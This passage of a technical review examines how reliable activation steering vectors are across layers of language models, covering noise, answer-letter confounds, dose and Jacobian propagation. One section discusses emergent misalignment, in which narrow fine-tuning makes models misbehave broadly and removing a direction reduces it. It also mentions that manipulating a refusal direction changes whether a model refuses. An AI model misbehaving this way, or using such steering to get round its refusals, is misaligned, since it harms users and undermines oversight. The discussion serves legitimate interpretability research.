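The halves must contain different questions, because shared questions can make the vectors at two layers look alike. Researchers usually record every layer in one pass over the same prompts, and the residual stream carries much of each question's residual from one layer to the next, so the errors at the two layers point in similar directions. In an extreme case, the concept's direction at layer 25 is perpendicular to its direction at layer 13, but the residuals pass through unchanged. With ten pairs, $\text{tr}(S) = 9\|m\|^2$ and mean differences of equal length, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. A cosine of about 0.5 could therefore mean no drift if the vectors came from different questions, or complete drift if they came from the same ones.

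Confounds survive the correction because both halves contain them. The formula estimates the cosine between the concept plus the confound, $c + f$, at one layer and the same sum at the other, so it doesn't show which part changed. If $c$ and $f$ are perpendicular and equally long, the corrected cosine is 0.5 whether the confound or the concept turns by 90 degrees while the other stays fixed. Word choice, which may explain why some of the risk-taking vectors persisted across layers, would easily produce a high corrected cosine.

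Finding a confound requires different data. A researcher can rebuild the vector from examples with the same concept but the suspected confound absent or reversed, then check whether the direction changes.

### The answer letter

The answer letter is a potential confound in Contrastive Activation Addition, because the activations separated by letter at every layer that Panickssery and colleagues plotted.

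Let $t$ be the letter's contribution to a difference when "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour. When "B" shows it, the contribution is $-t$. If each letter shows the behaviour in exactly half of the questions, the contributions cancel in the average. If "A" shows it in 60 per cent of them, $0.2t$ remains however large the dataset is, and the letter is a confound. If the researcher assigns the letters at random across $N$ questions without balancing them, the remainder typically has length $\|t\|/\sqrt{N}$, and the letter is a source of noise.

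In *TOPOSTEER*, a paper mainly about choosing layers, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) show how large this contribution can be. They studied six personality traits, each with about 700 pairs of "Yes" and "No" answers. For each trait, they linked the individual differences into a tree with the smallest total length, then cut the longest link. At all 32 layers of the model, this split the differences into the same two groups of 350. The groups are separated along what the paper calls the answer-polarity axis, which reflects whether "Yes" or "No" was the matching answer. Position along this axis barely indicates whether an activation came from a matching answer, and the component along it cancels in the steering vector because the data were balanced.

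The axis does affect measurements on individual pairs. If $t$ is three times as long as $c$ and perpendicular to it, each difference has a cosine of 0.32 with the concept even if there is no other variation. By the earlier formula this looks like $\text{tr}(S) = 9\|m\|^2$, but a balanced average contains none of that error. For the split-half test, each half should be balanced separately. A random split of a balanced dataset can put too many "Yes" questions in one half and too few in the other, which gives the two vectors opposite errors and lowers their cosine.

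Balancing the data does not remove every effect of the answer format. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced both the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers, then steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets. Models were still easier to steer towards the matching answer when it had a particular letter or word. The letter that made steering easier varied by dataset. It was "B" for questions about accepting correction and "A" for questions about self-awareness. Letter and word together explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but little in others.

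One possible reason is that the letter's contribution does not simply change sign when the answers swap. By the middle of the network, the model has combined the letter with the content of the option, so the two contributions need not cancel exactly. A vector with some "Yes" left in it would help steering on questions where "Yes" is the matching answer and hurt it where "No" is. This would fit the finding that almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way on several datasets, and that the datasets that were hard to steer often had two separate clusters of inputs. But the model's later layers could also respond unevenly to a perfectly balanced vector, and these results do not distinguish the two explanations.

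### Agreement between examples predicts steering

Tan and colleagues also found that mostly the same datasets were steerable in both models, which suggested that differences in steerability came from the behaviours or the questions rather than from one model. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations used to make the vectors.

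They used 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. They steered at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1 and measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the matching answer and the other answer. Steering widened the gap on average but narrowed it for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across individual datasets.

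Two measurements predicted how well steering worked on a dataset. The first was the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Datasets with a higher average had larger effects and fewer questions where the effect went the wrong way. The second was the distance between the means of the two sets of activations along the vector's direction, relative to their spread. The two measurements were correlated, as we'd expect, since large residuals lower both.

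Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the vectors are too noisy. In Braun's thesis, a single difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. In the noise model, a ratio of 2 means that $\text{tr}(S)$ is about three times $\|m\|^2$, and a ratio of 4 means about fifteen times. With 250 pairs, the steering vector's expected cosine with $m$ is 0.99 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

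The vectors from the worst datasets were already close to what unlimited data of the same kind would have given, so noise is not the main reason those datasets failed.

Braun also measured how many pairs the vectors need to stabilize. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. The smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosine, but only by about 0.03 under the noise model for a dataset with a ratio of 4. Vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely. A drift measurement from a few dozen pairs therefore needs the split-half correction, but one from several hundred may not.

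Braun's explanation for the low agreement is that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly, because different questions change the activations in different ways. The answer letter could also lower agreement if its contribution is large compared with the behaviour's, and a weak behaviour would have the same effect. The results are correlations in one model at one layer, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

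In the thesis, classifiers fully separated the two sets of activations even in a dataset that steered poorly. Braun trained the classifiers on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and checked the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even randomly labelled ones. The separation would need to be tested on new questions before it could count as evidence that the behaviour was present along some other direction.

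High agreement is no guarantee either. Braun made vectors in seven ways, some with the answer letter already filled in and some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. With instructions and no answer letter, the differences agreed so well that vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the full-data vector. Yet no way of making the vectors steered clearly better than the others. The likely reason is that every pair then contains much the same contrast between instructions, which adds the same large component to every difference. The noise model would count this as part of $m$, and it could be concept, confound or both. (Braun tested all the vectors on the plain question format, which may have put the ones made with instructions at a disadvantage.)

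For the same behaviour and the same questions, cosines between the seven kinds of vector ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, a range far too wide to be explained by noise at 250 pairs. Changing the prompt format while staying at one layer can therefore change a vector's direction as much as moving many layers does, so comparisons across layers have to keep the format fixed.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tests similar measurements in a synthetic setting where each feature's true direction is known. Agreement and signal-to-noise measures strongly tracked how closely the recovered vector matched the true one. This supports using these measures to judge an estimate, although real datasets can have confounds that a synthetic one lacks.

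Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, argues that failures on individual inputs are not noise. In this account, each input has a main axis along which the concept changes, surrounded by perpendicular directions, only some of which help to activate the concept. The helpful directions vary from input to input and cannot be identified from the main axis. Gao reports this pattern for 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. If this account is right, part of the residual in the noise model is real information about how an input represents the concept. More examples would then make the average more precise without making it suit every prompt, which is consistent with Braun's numbers.

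### Many vectors with the same effect

The noise model assumes a target $m$, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's outputs cannot identify one correct vector for a behaviour. A small enough steering vector $\alpha v$ changes the output scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ gives the change in each score per unit change in each entry of the activation. If $J$ sends some direction $u$ to zero, then $v$, $v + u$ and $v + 2u$ all have the same effect under this approximation.

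A $u$ with exactly zero effect may not exist. Language models have far more output scores than entries per activation, so $J$ could in principle respond to every direction. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect $J$ to respond to far fewer directions in practice, but they did not measure this. Directions with almost no effect probably exist, which is enough for the argument to matter.

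Their experiment is less convincing. They made vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs each, at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared each vector with versions that had a random perpendicular vector added, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 1, mainly by counting marker words. According to the abstract of the conference version, the perturbed vectors produced 95 to 100 per cent of the original effect.

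In the detailed results, the figures that match this range come from steering with the random perpendicular vector *alone*. It is more likely that the scores hardly responded to steering than that a random vector makes text about as formal or polite as the real steering vector does. Differences of about 0.02 in the formality scores amounted to less than 2.5 per cent, so the scores were apparently around 0.9, near the top of the scale, and unsteered text might have scored the same.

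When Venkatesh and Kurapath added the random vector to the real one, average scores changed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. We would see this too if neither vector did much. They had also predicted a high correlation between the two sets of scores, but with ten random vectors per trait it was only between 0.02 and 0.41. The perturbation may have been small. They say they chose its size to keep the total length about the same, but adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. If the length increases by 1 per cent, the perturbation is only 14 per cent as long as the original vector, and the cosine between the original and perturbed vectors is 0.99.

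Even a perfect version of this result would not rule out a single true direction. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction $g$, so that the effect of a vector $v$ is $g \cdot v$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $g$. If $v$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $g$, adding a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to $v$, changes the effect by only about 5 per cent. Many different vectors can therefore steer the model about equally well, even though it responds to only one direction.

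Deliberately chosen perpendicular directions can matter much more. Gao found that strengthening the perpendicular part of a steering vector made the target concept appear and the text break down sooner.

The difference of means is also well defined, regardless of what we can infer from the outputs. It depends on the activations and the examples, and converges on $m$ as the number of examples grows. But because of non-identifiability, we can't conclude that a vector is how the model represents a behaviour just because it changes that behaviour.

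Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest extra requirements that could narrow the choice. One is that a vector should stay valid across sets of prompts with different incidental features, which would help expose confounds. Another is that it should change predictably from layer to layer, but a confound can do this too. In *TOPOSTEER*, for example, the "Yes" and "No" groups had the same members at every layer.

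The argument about random directions also applies to estimation noise in steering vectors. In the earlier example with ten pairs, the vector has a cosine of only 0.73 with $m$, but it still contains all of $m$. The noise makes it 38 per cent longer than $m$. If the researcher scales it to a fixed dose, the part along $m$ falls to 73 per cent of what a clean vector would supply. A larger multiplier can restore that part, but it also adds more noise. Real residuals are probably more harmful than random directions, because they lie along directions in which prompts differ, and the model likely uses those directions.

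## Using a vector at a layer it was not taken from

With several hundred balanced pairs, noise is usually too small to decide whether a steering vector works. But an accurate vector from layer 13 may still do little at layer 25. The argument that it should fail goes like this:

1. The concept has a different direction at the new layer.
2. The layers after the injection layer respond mainly to the native direction there.
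3. The dose no longer fits, because activations at the new layer have a different typical length.
4. Therefore the moved vector has a weaker effect, or a different one.

The argument is plausible, but researchers have steered models with vectors moved across several layers. In most of these cases they moved the vector to an earlier layer, which matters a lot.

### What a low cosine leaves open

The first premise, about direction, holds for only some vectors. Risk-taking vectors eight layers apart were almost unrelated, but Nguyen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.82 between two hint vectors 26 layers apart.

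A low cosine also doesn't show whether later blocks replaced the old direction or only added to it, but a projection does. Take the dot product of the earlier vector $v_a$ and the later vector $v_b$, and divide by the squared length of the earlier one:

$$p = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|^2}$$

For the toy vector (2, −1, 0), $p$ is 0 if the later vector is (1, 2, 0) and 1 if it is (4, 3, 0). In the second case, the old vector could still steer the model at the later layer. (This is a calculation, not a published test. The two vectors should come from different questions, because shared noise would raise $p$.)

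### Which directions the later layers respond to

A difference of means taken at a layer describes how two sets of examples differ there. Later layers may not respond mainly to that difference, and I think the assumption that they do is the weakest premise.

The best evidence that a vector's direction matters comes from vectors that researchers trained instead of extracting. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each layer that makes a model better at mathematics. At each of layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also trained a second vector that had to be perpendicular to the first. Neither perpendicular vector performed as well as the original, so direction matters at those layers.

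Other results suggest the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues got similar effects from vectors that were nearly perpendicular to the difference of means. Sinii and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 forum post by Jacob and Turner, who report in its title more than 800 "orthogonal" vectors for writing code.

A layer may not have a single direction of its own for a vector from another layer to match. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares vectors trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt. Vectors trained for one layer at a time were nearly perpendicular to those trained for all layers together. This makes sense because a vector used alone has to produce the whole effect, while vectors used at every layer can each produce part of it. The best vector for a layer therefore depends on what the researcher adds at other layers.

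*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests several directions in two models, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the effect of giving the model the target task's activations at all later layers. In Llama, the target task's steering vector scored 0.82, a different task's vector scored −0.03 and a random direction scored −0.32, as the premise predicts. In Qwen, the target task's vector scored 0.54 and a different task's vector scored 0.67, so the effect depended little on which task the vector was for.

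The same experiment also tested each prompt's natural target direction, roughly the direction the activation would move if the prompt called for the target task. It scored 0.61 in Qwen but −0.10 in Llama, where the constructed vector worked so well. The constructed vector's success in Llama therefore didn't come from imitating the model's normal activations.

Similarity between vectors is also an imperfect guide to their effects. Raj steered models with the vector for one behaviour and measured the effect on another. The cosine between the two behaviours' vectors was a significant but modest predictor of that effect. Raj compared behaviours rather than layers, but the argument that steering vectors fail at other layers also relies on inferring a small effect from a low cosine.

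A vector moved to another layer may still fail, even though many vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two vectors as equivalent if adding either one at a given layer produces the same output for every prompt and strength. Because the definition applies to one layer at a time, two vectors could be equivalent at layer 13 but not at layer 25, if the difference between them affects the output only when added at layer 25. An impurity in a vector can therefore have no effect at the extraction layer but unwanted effects at another.

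To work at another layer, a steering vector needs a large enough component along directions that the remaining layers respond to, and not too much along directions that have other effects. It doesn't have to match the vector taken from that layer.

### A dose example

Suppose a vector of length 5 works well at a layer where activations have length 20, so the vector is 25 per cent as long as the activations. At a later layer where activations have length 100, the same vector with the same multiplier is only 5 per cent as long. Multiplying it by 5 restores the original 25 per cent.

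A fivefold increase is realistic. At the growth rates *Intrinsic Structure* measured, it takes about 6 layers in Qwen3-8B-Base and about 21 in Gemma-2-2B.

Moving a vector to an earlier layer causes the opposite problem. A vector of length 25 taken from the later layer has a dose of 125 per cent at the earlier one, so it is longer than the activation it is added to.

Changing the multiplier could correct for differences in dose between layers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers emotion in a speech model, scales each vector by the median length of activations at its layer. This is meant to make a given strength setting equivalent at every layer, but the code also multiplies the strength by a factor that falls steadily to zero at layer 31. With a setting of 0.30, the dose is 30 per cent at layer 0 and about 15 per cent at layer 16.

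*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* uses a different rule:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat{v}_\ell$$

Here $\hat{v}_\ell$ is the vector scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of activations along it. This rule is sensible for native vectors but risky for moved ones. If activations at the new layer hardly vary along the moved direction, $\sigma_\ell$ is small and the rule adds a short vector. The vector might then fail because it is too short, and the researcher would wrongly blame its direction.

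Correcting the dose also adds an unwanted change when the direction is partly wrong. In the example, suppose that the moved vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the native vector at the later layer, and that only the part along the native vector has the desired effect. To get a length of 25 along the native vector, the researcher has to add a vector of length 50. The perpendicular part then has length 43, which is much larger than the intended change.

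### Why moving a vector earlier is easier

Suppose a researcher takes a vector $v$ from layer 28 and adds it at layer 24. Since each block adds its output to the residual stream, the change in the activation after layer 28 is

$$\delta_{28} = v + \sum_{k=25}^{28} \Delta\text{block}_k$$

where $\Delta\text{block}_k$ is the change that the added vector causes in the output of block $k$. If those four blocks ignore the vector, the sum is zero and $v$ arrives at layer 28 unchanged. The result is the same as adding it at layer 28 in the first place, whatever direction the concept has at layer 24.

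In this case too, the vector reaches layer 28 with its original length and therefore its original dose. But its dose is higher at layer 24, where activations are shorter, and this may disturb the blocks in between so that the changes in their outputs no longer sum to zero.

Now suppose the researcher takes a vector from layer 13 and adds it at layer 25. Blocks 14 to 25 have already run, so they can't transform the added vector. If they normally change the concept's vector from (2, −1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), the blocks after layer 25 receive the added vector as (2, −1, 0), a form they may not use. There are also fewer blocks left to act on it.

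The argument that a steering vector will fail is much stronger when the vector is added after the layer it was taken from than when it is added before. A vector added earlier still passes through its extraction layer, although the blocks in between may change it.

Copying isn't the only way to move a vector. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) gives a formula for converting it:

$$z_s = \Phi_{p \to s}\, z_p$$

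The vector $z_p$ comes from layer $p$, and $\Phi_{p \to s}$ is a matrix that approximates what the blocks between layers $p$ and $s$ do to a small change. In the toy case, the matrix would turn (2, −1, 0) into (1, 2, 0), which the researcher would then add at the later layer. To move a vector to an earlier layer, the formula uses the matrix's pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest of the earlier changes that come closest to producing the later vector.

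If a converted vector works where a copied one fails, the copy probably failed because the concept's direction changed between layers. If both fail at a suitable steering strength, the later layers may no longer be using the concept.

### The layer 13 vectors of Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues took their steering vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added them at earlier and later layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they had a larger effect than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

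Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour, not one specific to a layer. The results at earlier layers don't show this, because a vector added at layer 10 can stay in the residual stream until layer 13 and have its usual effect there, even if layer 10 represents the behaviour in a completely different direction. The results between layer 13 and the drop are better evidence, but they cover only a few layers.

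The larger effects at earlier layers could be due to a higher dose, meaning the vector's length relative to the activations. The vector had the same length at every layer, but the activations were shorter at earlier ones. The effects could also be larger because a vector added earlier passes through more blocks. These explanations are hard to separate without testing a range of multipliers at each layer.

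Dose is a poor explanation for the drop at layer 17. At the growth rates in *Intrinsic Structure*, the dose would fall gradually, by between a quarter and two thirds over four layers. A gradual fall could still cause a sudden failure if steering requires a minimum dose, but a larger multiplier should then restore the effect.

A change of direction doesn't fit well either, because the cosines between native vectors also fall gradually with distance. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by this point the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it no longer has the same effect. Their layer sweep supports this, because native vectors also work best at layer 13 and nearby layers. If the native vector at layer 20 does little, we shouldn't expect the layer 13 vector to do much there, even if the two match closely.

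Models that process images give a clearer example of this. *Line of Sight* (2025) adds steering vectors at the token positions that hold an image, and finds that vectors of the same size have less effect in deeper layers. That result alone could mean that deeper layers need larger vectors. But the paper also finds that setting the activations at all image positions to zero at any single layer after layer 12 has almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. By then the model has already moved the information it needs to other positions, so changing the direction or size of a vector at the image positions would not help much.

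A similar deletion test would be useful in Llama 2. If removing the behaviour's native direction from layer 17 onwards doesn't change the answer, the later layers aren't using it.

### Vectors from late layers, added earlier

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, took a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder and used it at another layer. The steering vector for a feature is its direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. They wanted models to answer from a document in the prompt when the document contradicts what the models learned in training. For example, if someone has replaced the correct name in a passage with another, the model should give the new name.

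One feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B was especially good at making the model's answers match the document. Zhang and colleagues added its vector at the last token of the prompt and counted how many answers changed to match. When they added the same vector at earlier layers, the effect was about as strong as at layer 28.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the features from other layers whose directions were most similar to this feature's. Adjacent layers had very similar features, but both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance from layer 28. The researchers estimate that the pattern forms and takes effect mainly in layers 26 to 29.

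These results fit the vector staying in the residual stream until it reaches the layers that use it. They also suggest that the direction hardly changes over the nearest few layers, so the first premise may not apply there. The features that Zhang and colleagues found in more distant layers look less like the layer 28 feature, and presumably work by causing later blocks to activate it.

This result covers one feature and one task, and the dose (the vector's strength relative to the layer's activations) probably varied. Zhang and colleagues normally set a single feature's strength at twice its largest recorded activation, whatever the injection layer, so an earlier layer would get a higher dose. This could hide some loss of effect, although they also found that too much strength reduces the effect.

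McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) moved vectors further in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, with features from an autoencoder trained on layer 50, but added the vectors at layer 33 because this "produced higher-quality results". In one example, the user asked how to calculate a probability while the researchers added a feature for body positions. The model started explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, so the vector still conveyed its concept 17 layers before the layer it was taken from.

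In their study of how models recover from steering, McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer informally and adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100, compared with around 90 without steering. This adjustment avoids steering too strongly or too weakly, but it also makes every feature look about equally strong. When they used the same strength for all features, it was too much for some and too little for others, even at the same layer.

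### Moving a vector past the last block

Sinii and colleagues ran a rare test in the harder direction, with the native vector for comparison. They trained a vector for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then added it after the final block instead of before it, so it could affect the output only through the final normalisation and the token scores.

At its original layer, this vector gave an average accuracy of 36.9 per cent on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 14.3 per cent for the unsteered model under the same sampling. After it was moved, its accuracy fell to close to that of the last layer's own vector, which reached 29.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

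The moved vector lost part of its effect because it skipped the final block, and a vector taken from the new layer would have done no better. If Sinii and colleagues had compared the moved vector only with itself at its original layer, the loss would have looked like a failure to transfer.

The move covers only one layer, and reinforcement learning may produce vectors unlike a difference of means. Still, the result shows why a native control is necessary.

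### Removing a direction at every layer

Some researchers take a direction from one layer and remove it at all layers. If $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - (\hat{v} \cdot h_\ell)\,\hat{v} \qquad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

The term in brackets measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and the operation subtracts exactly that amount. There is no multiplier to choose, so the dose premise doesn't apply.

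The best example of using a vector at other layers comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Soligo and colleagues took a difference-of-means direction from layer 24 of such a model and removed it at every layer. The share of misaligned answers fell from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Researchers can also change whether a model refuses by manipulating a refusal direction.

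Successfully removing misalignment with one vector at every layer doesn't show that misalignment has the same direction throughout the model, because removal would also work if the direction changed completely. Suppose the concept lies along (2, −1, 0) at layer 13, and later blocks read it there and rewrite it as (1, 2, 0) by layer 25. Removing (2, −1, 0) at every layer deletes the concept at layer 13, so the later blocks have nothing to rewrite. Removing (1, 2, 0) at every layer also works, because it deletes the rewritten version as soon as it appears. In both cases, the concept needs to lie along the removed direction at only one point in the model for removal to work.

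Adding a vector once tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it everywhere tests whether the direction is necessary somewhere. A direction can be necessary but not sufficient if the behaviour also depends on something else, and sufficient but not necessary if the model has another way to produce the behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction from the weight changes made in fine-tuning, but misalignment fell only from 17 to 13 per cent. The fine-tuned weights apparently don't have to write this direction themselves, because other parts of the network can produce it in response to what they do write. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a related result for a small set of directions. Removing them from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates during training didn't.

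Soligo and colleagues also compared models trained on different narrow datasets and found that their directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Because this compares different models rather than layers of one model, it does not measure how much the direction changes with depth. An experiment could show where the layer 24 direction still matters by removing it at one layer at a time and comparing the effect with that of removing each layer's own direction.

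The number of layers matters for additions as well. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replacing the activations at all later layers with those for the target task produced the target answer on every prompt in both Qwen and Llama. Replacing the activation at only one layer had 1.4 per cent of that effect in Qwen and a slightly negative effect in Llama. That activation was a natural one from the correct layer, so it can't have had the wrong direction or size. Presumably the later layers recovered the original task from somewhere else, such as other token positions.

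*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar result for steering with the weights of linear probes. Steering at a single layer changed the probe readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers made the change last to the output.

A vector that works when a researcher adds it at every layer may therefore fail when added at any single layer, including the one it came from. Such a failure would tell us little about whether the vector can work at a layer it was not taken from.

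### Crossing every extraction layer with every injection layer

The direct way to separate the causes of failure is to take a vector from each layer and add it at every layer. The results form a grid with a row for each extraction layer and a column for each injection layer, and the results for native vectors lie on the diagonal. The layer sweep by Panickssery and colleagues covers the diagonal for Llama 2, and their transfer test covers the row for layer 13. Neither experiment used matched doses.

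Making the vectors is quick, but testing them takes longer. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations of source layer and target layer, which means 5,120 tests at five doses each. Using eight evenly spaced layers would reduce this to 320 tests, which is manageable for a behaviour that researchers can score automatically.

The doses should be fractions of the typical activation length at the injection layer, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The researcher should test several because a moved vector may work best at a different dose from the native vector. They should also measure text quality at each dose, so that a strong effect on broken text doesn't count as success.

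Every column needs a random vector of the same length, to show how much any disturbance of that size changes the score. A stricter control is a vector computed from examples with shuffled labels, which reflects how real activations vary but gives no consistent reason to expect the behaviour in it. Raj used both controls at native layers, and the steering vectors clearly outperformed them. The Qwen result, where a vector for the wrong task did better than the right one, suggests adding a vector for an unrelated behaviour too.

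The native vector is just as important, because some layers are difficult to steer with any vector. With Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only about 21 per cent accuracy when steered at layers 23 and 24, compared with 35.5 per cent at layer 22 and 38.2 per cent at layer 25. They traced the problem to a normalisation step in layer 25. Someone who moved a vector from layer 15 to layer 23 and saw it fail could easily blame the vector rather than the layer.

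The four causes would leave different patterns in the grid:

| Cause of failure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Estimation noise | Native vectors also do badly, and more examples help |
| A change of direction | Native vectors work, but moved vectors do worse at every dose, especially over long distances |
| A wrong dose | Moved vectors fail at their original length and work at a matched dose |
| A layer that does not use the concept | The whole column fails, including the native vector |

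The patterns could overlap. A vector applied at an earlier layer might work despite a change of direction, because its effect still reaches the layer it was taken from. The two sides of the grid's diagonal therefore need separate analysis. Converted vectors would help with the side where vectors are applied at later layers.

No one appears to have published the whole experiment. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They tested four extraction depths, four injection depths and a range of strengths in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 targets that included mentioning cats, sounding angry and refusing to answer. They wanted to find which text and token positions make the best vectors, so for each kind of source they report only the best score across all layers and strengths. They don't report scores for the individual combinations,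 which would show whether vectors do worse at other layers than at the one they were taken from.

In the paper's main result, difference-of-means vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour succeeded 77 per cent of the time in Gemma. Vectors averaged over answers alone succeeded only 32 per cent of the time, even though those answers displayed the behaviour. This is another reason to keep the prompt format fixed across layers when running the full grid.

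Ye and colleagues also used only 16 prompts for each vector. In the earlier noise example, a vector computed from 16 pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.80 with the true mean. That may be accurate enough to compare sources, but a grid meant to measure changes of direction would need more examples or the split-half correction.

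## What later layers do to an added vector

A vector added at layer 13 rarely reaches layer 25 unchanged, because it changes the outputs of the blocks in between. The propagated shift is the total change the vector causes in the activation at the later layer. The remaining layers respond to this shift, which can differ from the added vector in length and direction.

### The Jacobian

If a small vector $v$ enters a block, the block's output changes by about $Bv$. The matrix $B$ holds the block's local sensitivities, meaning how much each entry of its output changes per unit change in each entry of its input. The block adds its output to the stream, so the shift after the block is $v + Bv$, or $(I + B)v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Over several blocks these factors multiply:

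$$\delta_k \approx Jv, \qquad J = (I + B_k)\cdots(I + B_{\ell+1})$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the propagated shift at layer $k$, and $J$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to layer $k$.

If the native vector at layer $k$ is $J$ times the native vector at layer $\ell$, then adding the layer $\ell$ vector produces the layer $k$ vector at layer $k$. Attention is one reason this relationship can fail. When the two sets of examples differ in an instruction near the start of the prompt, each layer brings more of that difference to the final token, so the later native vector contains information that the earlier one lacks. CAA mostly avoids this problem because its paired prompts differ only in the final answer letter.

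Even in CAA, $J$ varies from question to question. The later native vector is the average of the questions' differences after each has been multiplied by its own $J$, which is not the same as multiplying the average difference by an average $J$. The formula is also an approximation that holds only for small changes, and the difference between two answers may not be small.

A two-dimensional example shows the effects of attention and size. Suppose one block lies between the two layers, and it adds half of the first entry to the second. On examples that show the behaviour, it also adds 2.5 to the second entry because of a word earlier in the prompt. If the earlier native vector is (1, 0), then

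$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jv = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad v_{\text{later}} = (1,\ 3)$$

The propagated shift has a cosine of 0.71 with the later layer's native vector. It matches that vector's first entry but has only a sixth of the second, because the new prompt doesn't contain the word that supplied the rest.

Now suppose the block can never add more than 1 to the second entry in response to the first, and that the first entry of the unsteered activation is 1. Adding $v$ still gives a shift of (1, 0.5). Adding $4v$ gives (4, 0.5) instead of the (4, 2) that the Jacobian predicts, so the larger multiplier changes the direction of the shift as well as its length.

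In real models the linear approximation works for small multipliers. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, steered at layer 20, and Qwen2.5-7B, steered at layer 14. It measured the log ratio between the probability of an answer that shows the concept and that of a matched answer that shows the opposite. As the multiplier increases, this log ratio rises roughly in a straight line at first, then levels off. The combined probability of the two answers, which the paper uses to measure whether the model can still do the task, peaks near a multiplier of zero and falls on both sides. The paper attributes this fall to activations leaving the region where they normally lie. The levelling off could have a simpler cause, since the final normalisation limits how much a longer vector can change the output.

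### One trained vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues measured propagated shifts directly, using their vectors for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one vector at a time, starting from zero, and kept the model's weights fixed. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and training adjusted the vector to make correct solutions more likely.

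Many layers worked about equally well. In Qwen, single vectors at most layers reached an average accuracy of 35 to 40 per cent. Vectors at all layers together reached 42.9 per cent and full fine-tuning 43.8 per cent. Perhaps, then, an early vector simply turns into the later layers' vectors as it propagates. Sinii and colleagues tested this with two measures, each an average over tokens $x$:

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\delta_k(x),\ \bar{\delta}_k)\big], \qquad \text{native alignment} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\delta_k(x),\ s_k)\big]$$

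Here $\bar{\delta}_k$ is the average shift at layer $k$, and $s_k$ is the vector trained at that layer. Consistency measures whether the added vector causes a similar shift everywhere, and native alignment measures whether that shift resembles $s_k$.

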